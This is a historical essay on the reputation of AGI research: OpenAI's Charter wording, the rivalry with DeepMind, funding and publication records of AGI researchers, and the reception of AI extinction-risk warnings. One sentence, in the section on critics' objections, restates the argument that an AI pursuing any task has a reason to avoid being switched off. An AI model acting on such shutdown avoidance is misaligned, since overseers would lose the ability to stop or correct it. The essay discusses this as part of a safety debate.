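OpenAI openly used the term AGI in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. Altman sent Musk a draft on April 2, a week before the planned release. Compared with the earlier documents, the Charter shows that OpenAI's public language had come to match its private language.

| | Altman's email, June 2015 | Launch statement, December 2015 | Charter draft, April 2018 |
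|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the goal | "General AI" | "Human-level AI" | "Artificial general intelligence (AGI)" |
| OpenAI's part in it | Create the first one | Be a leading institution when it comes within reach | "Attempt to directly build" it |
| Date | None | "Hard to predict" | None |
| Danger | Safety a "first-class requirement" | Could damage society | A race that leaves no time for precautions |

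In the draft, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". The published definition, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, omits "creative". This change made the definition harder to meet, because a machine now had to outperform people at most paid work of every kind. The published version is close to the employment test Nilsson proposed in 2005. It also gave a term with an embarrassing past a meaning that economists could at least try to measure.

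Altman's covering note did not mention the term, and Musk's whole response to the draft was "Sounds fine". Neither of them commented on whether using the term in public was a bold step.

The change is consistent with a stigma that had weakened since 2015, but OpenAI was also in a stronger position. It now had a program that could beat strong players at the video game Dota 2 one-on-one, and Brockman believed it had the most talented team in the field for its size. A lab in that position can more safely use a word that a new lab might avoid. The founders were also used to saying "AGI" among themselves. Sutskever's email of July 2017 had the subject line "The business of building AGI".

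### Goal, team or rivalry?

The scientist Altman described complained that talking about AGI was ridiculous and that OpenAI's people weren't very good. Altman blamed "pettiness and rancor" toward a new group, so rivalry between laboratories may also have been a motive.

The complaint about the team has the least support. Bengio had reportedly doubted that OpenAI could find a better lead scientist than Sutskever, although this comes from Caldwell's memory of what Altman told him. Competitors also tried hard to hire the founding members, including Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, which they would have been unlikely to do for mediocre researchers. A critic could have meant something narrower, such as that Brockman came from the payments company Stripe and had no reputation in AI research, or that the group had published nothing together.

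Rivalry is much better documented. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project, and that its people had been cornering recruits at the Montreal conference. Altman was repeating what others had told him, but he did so within hours and to a partner who needed accurate information. OpenAI's founders also showed ill feeling toward DeepMind. Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", meant as a rebuke to DeepMind, and in early 2018 Brockman alleged in an email that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, to steal OpenAI's thunder.

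DeepMind was itself pursuing AGI, so its hostility cannot have been contempt for that goal. The other big laboratories could also resent OpenAI without finding AGI ridiculous. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence in the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". Scientists at those companies could read the announcement as an accusation that they couldn't be trusted with their own work. An eminent scientist might well have complained to reporters about it, regardless of their views on AGI.

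The records from 2015 therefore suggest that rivalry was the main source of the hostility around OpenAI's launch. The evidence of scorn for the AGI goal comes almost entirely from what Altman and Sutskever said years later. But the two motives are compatible. A scientist who wanted to discredit a competitor would choose the charge most likely to work on a reporter, and if Altman's account is accurate, the scientist he describes expected "they talk about AGI" to be damaging in December 2015.

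## Did talk of AGI cost academics grants, papers or jobs?

Academics depend on their peers' opinion more than founders with willing investors do, because other academics review their grant proposals, referee their papers and sit on hiring committees. If talking about AGI damaged careers, the damage should therefore be easiest to find in universities. The researchers who complain most directly about academic hostility to AGI describe disbelief and caution, but they do not name a grant, publication or post they lost because of it, and none of them quotes a referee's report or a letter from a funder. Over the same years several professors pursued AGI openly, and by 2020 public agencies were paying for research under that name.

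### What funders would pay for

In April 2021 a master's student asked the mailing list of OpenCog, Goertzel's software project, where to study for a doctorate in AGI (Rodriguez-Labra, 2021, *PhD locations for AGI*). Linas Vepstas, who had joined the project around 2008, replied that academia was "still actively hostile to the idea of AGI" and that he had never had a conversation on the topic that went well.

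Vepstas traced the hostility to money. He said that academics without grants can't pay graduate students or buy computer time, and young academics may lose their jobs, so they avoid proposals that "sound crazy". This is believable, and it would explain why the AGI researchers Legg knew in 2009 kept the subject out of their papers. But Vepstas was describing academics in general, and didn't mention applying for an AGI grant himself.

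The only career warning he remembered was about chaos theory. As a graduate student he had wanted to study chaos and fractals, but people told him that only cranks did so and that he would never get a job. He took the advice, the subject became famous soon afterwards, and he still regretted it. His story is good first-hand evidence that academics steer students away from disreputable subjects. It is a reasonable guess, by analogy, that they did the same with AGI.

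Goertzel joined the exchange a day later. Asked why AGI had so little support, he blamed doubts that anyone could achieve it "in a reasonable timeframe" and a fear of "bottomless research-dollar sinkholes". He also suspected that people found it hard to believe a computer could ever match the human mind, and that films like *The Terminator* had frightened them. A funder could reasonably hold the first two views about any project with no clear end. Goertzel had complained in 2010 that OpenCog lacked proper funding, but he didn't mention any particular refusal to the student.

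Researchers could also have kept AGI out of their proposals and done the work anyway. Goertzel came close to describing this on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. In the 1990s he worked at the University of Waikato in New Zealand with John Cleary, who he says was trying to build ambitious AGI systems based on probability. Cleary also helped to create WEKA, an early open-source toolkit for machine learning. According to Goertzel, a government grant to predict the menstrual cycles of cows paid for much of the work on WEKA. He told this as a joke about national priorities, saying that American grants of the time were all about killing people or spying on them. Cleary had large ambitions but relied on money for a small, practical task, as most scientists do. Nothing in Goertzel's account suggests that the grant proposal concealed work on AGI.

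Marcus Hutter, Legg's thesis adviser, got public money for something much closer to AGI. In 2004 the Swiss National Science Foundation was funding his project "Universal Artificial Intelligence" at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. A notice that Hutter reproduces in *Marcus Hutter in the Press* gives the aim as systems that learn from experience, "as is the case with the human mind". The Australian National University's *From Universal Induction to Intelligent Systems* describes a later project, which was meant to produce "a universal theory of intelligent learning systems" and guidance for people working on "smart software".

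"Universal" was Hutter's own technical term. His theory builds on universal induction, a mathematical account of how to predict any sequence that a computer could generate, and he put the word in the title of his 2005 book. The term AGI had also barely begun to circulate in 2004. There is therefore no need to suppose that he was being tactful or hiding anything, even though "universal" sounds like mathematics and "smart software" sounds useful.

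The strongest evidence against a general ban on AGI in grant proposals is a small exploratory grant from the US National Science Foundation, which Krishnaswamy (2020) announced in *Some Grant News* in September 2020. He shared the grant, titled "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI", with colleagues at Brandeis University and Boston College. In its public abstract, the National Science Foundation (2020) described the investigators as "addressing the challenge of creating Artificial General Intelligence" and expected AGI to bring significant benefits to society. The investigators proposed to build a simulated infant and a virtual world for it to explore, then test whether it could work out what blocks, containers and other small objects are good for, which human toddlers do easily.

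One of the universities used milder wording than the funder. Boston College's *Josh Hartshorne Receives NSF Idea Machine Grant* (2020) described the award as initial money for a long-term project on "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The university may have been cautious, or its press office may just have chosen words that alumni would understand.

Other agencies spent more on similar ambitions, in some cases without using the term AGI. DARPA funded a system that would learn about its surroundings as a toddler does. Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020) described this as giving machines common sense. The National Science Foundation (2020) gave a planning grant for an institute whose AI would match human intelligence on a new set of tests. The Australian Research Council's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General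 Intelligence* (2021) records a humanities, arts and social sciences grant with AGI in its title.

| Funder | Description of the aim | Start or announcement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, to Brandeis | "Creating Artificial General Intelligence" | October 2020 | $100,000 |
| National Science Foundation, planning grant | AI that matches human intelligence on new tests | October 2020 | $500,000 |
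| DARPA, to Oregon State University and partners | "Common sense", learned as a toddler learns | March 2020 | $8,741,152 |
| Australian Research Council | Managing the risks of "Artificial General Intelligence" | December 2020 | A$460,522 |

The DARPA project received more than 80 times as much as the Brandeis one, but DARPA was paying for four years' work by three universities, while the Brandeis grant was for a prototype. We therefore can't tell from these sums whether the same proposal would have received more money if it had said "common sense" instead of "AGI". The grants do show that in 2020 a researcher could write "AGI" in an application to a national science agency and get the money, but they don't show what would have happened in 2012.

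There is much less evidence for the early 2010s. Vepstas recalled that in about 2012 a group of believers in a "Manhattan Project" for AI persuaded officials in Brussels to spend billions of euros on one, and that the project failed. He couldn't remember its name, so his account is weak evidence, but he evidently didn't think ambitious projects put off all public funders.

Jeff Clune, a deep learning researcher then at the University of Wyoming, won a National Science Foundation award for young faculty in 2015 and a presidential early-career award in July 2019, according to *Jeff Clune*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. An article reproduced by the University of British Columbia (2021), where he had since become a professor, quotes him on an algorithm that might "bootstrap itself all the way up potentially to AGI". Both awards came before this remark, and it isn't known whether he mentioned AGI when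 he applied, so his case is weak evidence either way on whether talk of AGI affected funding.

There may also be few refusals to find. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum note at the start of *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) that most AI research is narrow and only some is dedicated to AGI. If hardly anyone applied for AGI grants, even a very hostile funder would have rejected few applications.

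### Rejected papers or separate venues?

AGI researchers had their own conference from 2008 and their own journal from about the same time. They may have started these because the main venues rejected their papers, or because they wanted to talk to each other.

Pei Wang of Temple University has the most informative publication record. He has worked since the 1980s on NARS, a reasoning system meant as a model of general intelligence. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1993 and 1994, and one in 2004 in *Artificial Intelligence*, among the field's most respected journals. After 2008 his publications shifted toward AGI venues. By 2020 he had published about twenty papers, alone or with others, in the proceedings of the AGI conference, and several articles in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*.

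Wang co-chaired the first AGI conference's program committee and co-edited its proceedings. People who start a conference usually send it their papers, so his publishing there may not have been a retreat. He also kept publishing elsewhere, with an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2012 and one on software for crisis response in an engineering journal in 2015.

Some outside venues also accepted papers with the term AGI, or its full form, in their titles. An IEEE computing conference published Wang's "Artificial general intelligence and classical neural network" in 2006, before Goertzel's book came out, and *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* published "Self in NARS, an AGI System" in 2018. In October 2004, Wang had presented a paper at the main American AI association's symposium on "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence".

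The two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, are missing from Wang's list. They were not the obvious place for his work on NARS, which is a system of logic, so their absence is less suspicious than it would be for a neural network researcher. His CV doesn't show whether he ever submitted papers to them, because scientists don't list rejections.

Goertzel's account of the AGI conference suggests that disagreement over methods helped keep it separate. He described the workshop that preceded it, which drew about 60 people to Maryland in 2006, as a gathering of "starry eyed mavericks" plotting against narrow AI. By 2020 the conference had grown to several hundred people, and he called it the main meeting for those who want AGI but doubt that neural networks alone will produce it. A deep learning researcher in 2015 might therefore have skipped it without objecting to the goal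 of AGI.

Fridman, the host, said that AGI was still "the outcast" at NeurIPS and similar conferences, and he wasn't sure that researchers there had accepted the term. Goertzel agreed that AGI was "somewhat away from the mainstream", but was more struck by how far it had come in fifteen years. Neither man mentioned a rejected paper.

Marcus Hutter's work shows that an AGI theory could appear in a mainstream journal if it came with enough mathematics. His central idea is AIXI, a definition of an agent that would do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate, but that would need infinite computing power to run. Wikipedia's *Marcus Hutter* lists a 2011 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* on approximating AIXI by random sampling. One of his coauthors was David Silver, who later led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. On *HomePage of Marcus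 Hutter*, Hutter counts more than 200 publications, so referees who objected to his ambition had many chances to reject his work, and he describes his books as developing a theory of "super-intelligent machines".

By 2020 well-known researchers were also willing to appear in the AGI journal. Wang had published a long article there on how to define artificial intelligence, and Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) collected responses to it in the same journal. The contributors included Legg, the Google researcher François Chollet, Peter Stone of the University of Texas, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton was a professor at the University of Alberta with one of the most secure reputations in the field, and a new PhD looking for a first job would have taken a bigger risk by publishing there.

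None of these accounts includes a reviewer's comment, so it is impossible to say whether any reviewer objected to the words "general intelligence", to the method, or to a lack of results.

### Posts, and the advice students got

Goertzel told Rodriguez-Labra that "a lot of us who were in academia and were into AGI" had left. He seemed to mean that universities had made it hard to stay, but he didn't say that anyone had lost a job. Some had gone into industry and paid their bills with narrow AI while working on AGI on the side. Others had found ways to fund small AGI teams inside companies that mostly did something else.

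His own departure from academic AI began with boredom, before the field had much opportunity to reject him. He told Fridman that he took his doctorate in mathematics, in 1989, because the work in AI departments then was "just astoundingly boring" and seemed wrongheaded. They were building expert systems, and he thought a machine should learn from experience.

In the same message to the student, Goertzel named five "hard-core AGI-ers" who held academic posts and supervised students: Wang, Schmidhuber, Kristinn Thórisson in Iceland, Claes Strannegård in Sweden and Paul Rosenbloom at the University of Southern California. He added that he knew of no department with a strong AGI program, only isolated professors. His list, which he called incomplete, shows that AGI researchers were not entirely shut out of academia. It is little help in estimating their odds of getting such posts, because nobody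 has counted the people who wanted one and didn't get it.

Of the careers covered here, Wang's comes closest to showing visible harm. He earned his doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter at Indiana University and spent about five years in industry, part of it at Goertzel's company. Temple hired him in 2001 as a visiting assistant professor, and he held that job for seven years before becoming an associate professor on the teaching track. Digital Futures' *Pei Wang* notes that the post is not on the tenure track. That is a modest position for someone who had published in *Artificial Intelligence*.

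Hiring committees could have had other reasons. Wang had been out of universities for years when he arrived at Temple, his logic-based method was not fashionable, and many capable scientists never get a tenure-track job. Temple also lets him lead a group of doctoral students called the Temple AGI Team, so it can't object strongly to the term. Unless a committee member says otherwise, his case doesn't count as a material penalty.

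Hutter and Schmidhuber did better. Hutter developed his theory of general intelligence in Lugano, then moved to the Australian National University, where he became a professor. Schmidhuber had talked about general intelligence for decades before he went to KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's *Wenyi Wang* names him as professor and director of the university's AI initiative. Both men also had conventional achievements. Schmidhuber is best known for helping to invent LSTM, a neural network that for years dominated speech recognition and machine translation. Sutton, too, had methods that thousands of people used, whatever they thought of his larger aims.

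Hutter writes in *Required Skills and Responsibilities for various AGI Job Roles* that in 2007 people regarded AGI as science fiction, and that "only 'crazy' people talked about or dared to work on it". He wrote this after 2022, with the same hindsight as the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and he mentions no loss of his own. He also reports that most of his doctoral students after Legg found jobs at DeepMind. Having an adviser who worked on AGI turned out to be a considerable advantage for them, though those who started before 2010 could not have known that it would be.

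The advice students received was milder than the word "crazy" suggests. Rodriguez-Labra had spoken to a couple of experienced professors about AGI and wrote, "I can see their disbelief in their eyes." He didn't say they had warned him off. Vepstas urged him to find AGI thinkers inside universities and suggested writing to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, saying that studying alone in a basement would be intellectual suicide. Goertzel recommended a doctorate on a related topic if necessary. He cited his son's supervisor, an AGI enthusiast who did research on automated theorem proving, but wondered whether such a professor would have scholarship money for a student working on AGI itself.

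That is practical advice to be discreet, and it supports the idea that students adjusted their topics to what someone would fund. Wang and Hutter also wrote study guides for people who wanted to work on AGI. Wang's *Suggested Education for Future AGI Researchers* lists roughly 25 courses, from discrete mathematics to the philosophy of science, and doesn't mention career risk. Neither Wang nor Hutter tells readers to avoid DeepMind or OpenAI, and nobody in the OpenCog exchange did either. Supervisors may well have given such warnings in private, where there would be no record of them.

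### Andrew Ng on both sides

Andrew Ng promoted the idea of human-level AI early and later criticized the talk about it. In the mid-2000s, he co-organized a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, the main neural network conference. Goertzel told Fridman that at about that time it was "very, very edgy" to mention AGI or human-level AI in a university seminar. He remembered people sticking to something practical in the seminar and saving AGI, along with time travel, for the bar afterwards. His account is compatible with the workshop if reactions depended on who was speaking and where, but it can't describe the whole field.

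The workshop did no visible harm to Ng's career. He later co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu.

Ng wrote in his letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, about seventeen years after the workshop, that the topic had been controversial then "and remains so today". He still considered AGI one of the grandest challenges of the age, and told readers who dreamed of working on it to keep dreaming. He was nostalgic for the earlier period, when a larger share of the few deep learning researchers worked on algorithms that might imitate how the brain learns. If he is right, deep learning researchers were more interested in something like AGI before they became successful than afterwards.

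Ng blamed the later reticence on hype. About a decade before he wrote, entrepreneurs had begun to argue that even a 1 percent chance of building AGI would make a company very valuable, and some "business titans" had believed them. The volume of hype, he said, "has made many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it". The founders say that brave people talked about AGI until the field stopped ridiculing the idea, but in Ng's account, loud talk about AGI in the early 2010s was part of the reason that careful people went quiet. He doesn't name the entrepreneurs, but DeepMind's founders were raising money on an AGI plan in those years.

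Ng then compared AGI with cold fusion. After hopes of cheap energy from it came to nothing, he wrote, serious researchers could for some years damage their standing just by discussing it. That remark is about cold fusion, not AGI. Ng evidently saw a similarity, but he said only that scientists shied away from AGI, and he gave no example of one who had suffered.

Ng also told a reporter that he thought AGI talk was loony. That fits with the letter if he meant the hype and not the research goal, although a junior researcher who heard the remark might not have noticed the difference. He had power over hiring and money at two large companies, so his scorn could have kept people quiet even if he never turned anyone down. The remark is still only social disapproval, and he is one of the few people on record as expressing it himself.

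### Weak work or a bad name?

A simpler explanation for any rejections that AGI researchers did receive is that the work was poor or nobody could test it. The best support comes from Vepstas, who had good reason to resist this explanation. He told Rodriguez-Labra that AGI is "strongly infested with cranks and crank writing". He said that a person with some training can mostly tell the cranks from the serious researchers in physics, but that this is a lot harder in AGI. He guessed that if you asked fifty AGI researchers for the correct approach, no two would agree, and he asked, "How do you secure funding in this environment?"

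By Vepstas's own later judgment, a reviewer in 2010 would have been right to reject a proposal for a system like his because it relied on hand-built knowledge. By about 2010 or 2012 he had built a system that passed language through a series of separate modules and drew on a database of common-sense facts. It resembled Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but IBM had more than a hundred programmers and he worked alone. At the time, he thought the design needed only more engineering and resources to reach AGI. Between 2012 and 2014 he concluded that it would never get there, because nobody could make its hand-built stores of knowledge complete or free of errors. Expert systems had failed for the same reason in the 1980s.

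The successes support the same conclusion. Hutter offered theorems, and the Brandeis team offered a simulated infant that would either learn to use a container or fail. Reviewers could check both without deciding whether AGI was a sensible goal. Wang's 2004 article in *Artificial Intelligence* made a specific argument about the limits of Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of updating beliefs with probability, and a referee could assess it without accepting NARS as a path to general intelligence.

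Poor work can't explain everything, however. Both the AGI researchers Legg knew and the seminar speakers Goertzel remembers hid their goal before any referee had read their work, because of how the term "AGI" sounded.

The two explanations also overlap. A reviewer with forty proposals to read may treat the term "AGI" as a warning sign because cranks are hard to tell from serious applicants. If most AGI proposals are bad, this is a sensible shortcut, but it is unfair to anyone who has written a good one. That applicant would lose funding because of the term, even though the reviewer sincerely believed the problem was quality.

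Only the reviewers' comments could distinguish these cases. American science agencies generally send those comments to the applicant, so anyone who lost a grant this way in the 2010s may still have the evidence in old emails.

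## Was warning about AGI punished more than aiming for it?

In the mid-2010s, deep learning researchers seem to have been more scornful of warnings that advanced AI might kill everyone than of ambitions to build it. David Krueger gives the most detailed account. He entered the field largely because he feared human extinction, and he argued about it with his supervisor. He remembers open mockery, and he has told Canadian legislators that researchers feared for their careers. His own career went well, although much of the money for his first laboratory came from donors who shared his concern.

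### Krueger in Montreal

In late 2012 Krueger was giving up on becoming a professional musician when he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. Before the course he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and afterwards only a couple of decades. He joined the deep learning group at the University of Montreal in 2013 as a master's student, wanting to know what the experts thought of the risk. He thought they might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have considered the risk. He found that most had never considered it, though a few were looking forward to AI replacing humanity.

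Krueger kept quiet at first because he didn't know how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once there was superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that it was hard to predict anything after that. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He says he doesn't remember the conversation very well, but if he has the outline right, a deep learning student could bring up superhuman AI among colleagues without embarrassment, and only Krueger's answer drew the looks.

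The argument became public after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and newspapers took up its warnings. Krueger remembers Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors, blaming the concern on people reading too much science fiction. Bengio sent the group's mailing list a Radio Canada appearance in which he played down the danger, along with an article about an open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with "the alarmists", though not entirely, and that the research agenda attached to the letter lacked urgency. The thread received 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

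The remaining 34 replies came from other people. Krueger, a master's student, had publicly contradicted the head of the laboratory, who answered him at length, and many colleagues joined in, which suggests that the subject was not forbidden. Krueger nevertheless felt he was now "out of the closet". He says that virtually everyone he talked to about the risk in those years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

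Krueger remembers Bengio as a little more hostile to the open letter than he was. He recalls that the article Bengio sent was critical of the letter. Krueger has published his first message in the thread, which quotes the article's correction. The same correction appears in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That article called the letter and its research agenda "remarkably even-handed" and attacked other journalists for turning them into a story about the apocalypse. Bengio had also signed the letter by May 2015, as had Hinton and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research, according to Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

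In the same message, he told the group that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He may have been trying to persuade them, but this would be a surprising description of a subject that could end a career.

### From mockery to politeness

Krueger says that by 2016 people had mostly stopped mocking him and started to treat the topic with ordinary respect. He partly credits the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. The paper, published that June, was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. It probably helped that researchers could work on problems like that without mentioning extinction.

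But attitudes had begun to change before the paper. V_V (2016) posted *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* on the forum LessWrong that January, quoting an interview in which Bengio doubted that dangerous AI was imminent. Krueger, by then a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, commented that Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng had all changed their positions on the issue. He saw "tremendous progress" in the machine learning community's attitude to extinction risk, but was pessimistic that it would be fast enough. Because he wrote this at the time, it is better evidence of when attitudes changed than his later statements.

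The new politeness puzzled him. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, a machine learning researcher at Harvard, compares academics' past wariness of the safety community to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger says in the same article that most academics saw the community as "very fringe". In a 2023 post quoted there, he partly blamed the community itself. He wrote that confident claims on LessWrong had led established researchers to conclude that people there were at the peak of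 "mount stupid", the point at which someone knows very little but is very confident.

Indifference may have been more common than mockery or suspicion. Introducing the *Max Tegmark* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman said that many machine learning and AI researchers don't spend much time thinking deeply about existential risk. Their indifference would have frustrated someone who expected a catastrophe, but researchers who aren't interested in a subject have little reason to punish a colleague for raising it.

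### Who feared for their careers?

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" and researchers had "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He was describing other people's fears, and he did not name any researcher or identify a lost job, grant or paper. He added that he had been talking about the risk at every chance for over a decade.

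Krueger's testimony also implies a longer period of stigma than his other accounts do. He gave it as a professor in Montreal, a post he took up in 2024, so "most of my time in the field" must extend to at least 2018. That is two years after he says the mockery gave way to politeness. The accounts are compatible if people were polite to him but still thought it unwise to join him. He was also asking the committee for immediate action, and a history of scientists staying silent out of fear helps explain why they had not raised the alarm sooner.

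Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, explained researchers' lack of concern differently, writing that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". In his account, after several rounds of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and many did not know the arguments for worrying. If most of the field had never heard those arguments, few researchers may have been keeping quiet about them out of fear.

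Krueger's own career shows no sign of a penalty. He stayed in the Montreal group for his doctorate, spent part of 2018 as an intern on DeepMind's safety team, and joined the Cambridge faculty in 2021. By then he had co-written a research agenda on "human existential safety", so the people who hired him could easily have learned what he believed. He later became a research director at the British government's AI Security Institute, then returned to Montreal as a professor. In 2025 he received a national AI chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. His CIFAR profile, *David Krueger*, gives his aim as "reducing the risk of human extinction" from AI. The same phrase appears in *David Scott Krueger*, his profile at Mila, the Montreal institute where he works.

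His papers are less explicit than his biographies. CIFAR's list includes several at NeurIPS and ICML with titles about "reward gaming" and "goal misgeneralization", two ways a trained system can end up pursuing the wrong thing. Anyone reporting a technical result might choose titles like these, so they don't show whether he was trying to get past hostile reviewers.

### Who paid for his work

When Krueger started his Cambridge laboratory, he got money from donors who were already worried about AI. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) announced a grant to him of up to $200,000 from the fund, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's future. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed a further $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, but the first $120,000 was to go back to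 the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended another $250,000 over four years under the heading of risks from advanced AI. If all this money arrived, the laboratory kept about $1.33 million.

There is no record that ordinary science funders rejected him, though that may be why he needed these donors. The Long-Term Future Fund instead said that Cambridge had made its offer after many scholarship deadlines had passed, that international students had few other sources of money in Britain, and that the group he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student. The CIFAR chair came later and is closer to ordinary science funding, since the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec support CIFAR.

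Because his early career relied on private money, it is also a poor test of how a public agency would have treated him. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have a "limited appetite" for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It doesn't say whether those agencies dislike the subject or just prefer other projects.

Two of the 27 recipients in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 round appear only as "Anonymous". One was an Oxford doctoral student in machine learning working on AI forecasting. He may have worried about his reputation, but the grant partly paid for meal replacements and a cleaning service, which could by itself explain why he wanted privacy.

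### Stuart Russell and other open worriers

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had as much standing as anyone who warned about AI in those years. He raised the subject on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013 and published an article on it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014. Krueger hoped this would end the claim that no serious researcher was worried.

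Krueger reports that the deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before machine learning. Only a few years earlier, neural networks had been the unfashionable approach. Russell may never have heard these remarks, and they did him no visible harm. In 2016 he founded a center at Berkeley for research on safe AI.

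Other established researchers had spoken up. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, named some of them in response to journalists who kept quoting the same few skeptics. The list included only full professors at good schools with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. It shows that people with secure reputations could talk about the danger, but it leaves out the students and junior researchers who had more to lose.

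In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. It invited no reporters and later declined to release a full list of names. According to Popular Science, the organizers wanted people to speak candidly without worrying about attribution. Many meetings have such rules, but these suggest that some guests would have been less frank in public.

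Even people involved in the open letter distanced themselves from its most alarming subject, superintelligence. Bart Selman of Cornell, who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. She said the aim had been to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

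Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, has described his own very mild opposition to a warning about AI. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about misuse of its new language model, GPT-2, and invited him to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss it. Carlini writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2, but only because it was too weak to do any harm, and that the people worried about later models had the better case.

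### Why the critics weren't worried

The critics of 2015 mostly thought dangerous AI was too far away to matter. One researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) said even a machine as intelligent as a mouse would be baffling in the near future. LeCun called human-level AI a difficult, if not hopeless, goal.

In the most quoted version of the argument, Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded one day, he argued, but it is hard to do anything useful about that before anyone has landed. Krueger answers that controlling advanced AI could take major scientific breakthroughs and an international agreement, so people need to start long before the danger arrives. They disagree partly about when that will be and partly about how much of the work can be done in advance. Ng has not changed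 his mind. In 2023 Krueger initiated a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Ng responded to it in a letter titled *Existential Risk?* with the words "I Don't Get It!"

Some critics also doubted the arguments about how AI would behave. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. In 2015, Krueger had already quoted a reply to this kind of argument on the mailing list, from the research agenda attached to the open letter. Even without a survival instinct, a system trying to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the task is, because it can't finish once it is off.

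Bengio also argued in the lab that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Krueger gives this as an example of how bad the objections were. But Bengio may have been making a sensible point, that size alone does not make a brain or a network clever. Selman made a similar point when he warned against assuming that more computing resources would bring an explosive rise in ability.

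Bengio later changed his mind, largely because scaling up models turned out to work. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) explains that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and understood its argument, but went on "looking the other way". Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 were far more capable than he expected, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

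By his own account, he sincerely believed the reassuring arguments and found it painful to think that work he was proud of might do great harm. He doesn't say he feared that speaking out would hurt his career. He also says that an open mind is incompatible with ridiculing other people's views as science fiction, which is roughly what Krueger remembers him doing. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end.

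### The goal, the date and the danger

The fairest comparison is between how the same people reacted to the goal of AGI and to warnings about it. Bengio was trying to close the gap between existing AI and human-level intelligence, and Ng had co-organized a workshop on human-level AI. Both accepted the goal, thought it was a long way off, and dismissed the danger. Talk of danger was also what made people stare at the bar in Montreal. But Ng also called talk of AGI loony, so he was harsh toward some people who shared the goal.

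Doubts about the timeline are harder to separate from doubts about the danger. Anyone who thought human-level AI was a century away would find a warning about it premature, so much of what Krueger took for hostility to his concern may have been disbelief in his timeline. A listener could also accept the timeline and still reject the danger, as the few colleagues who looked forward to AI replacing humanity presumably did.

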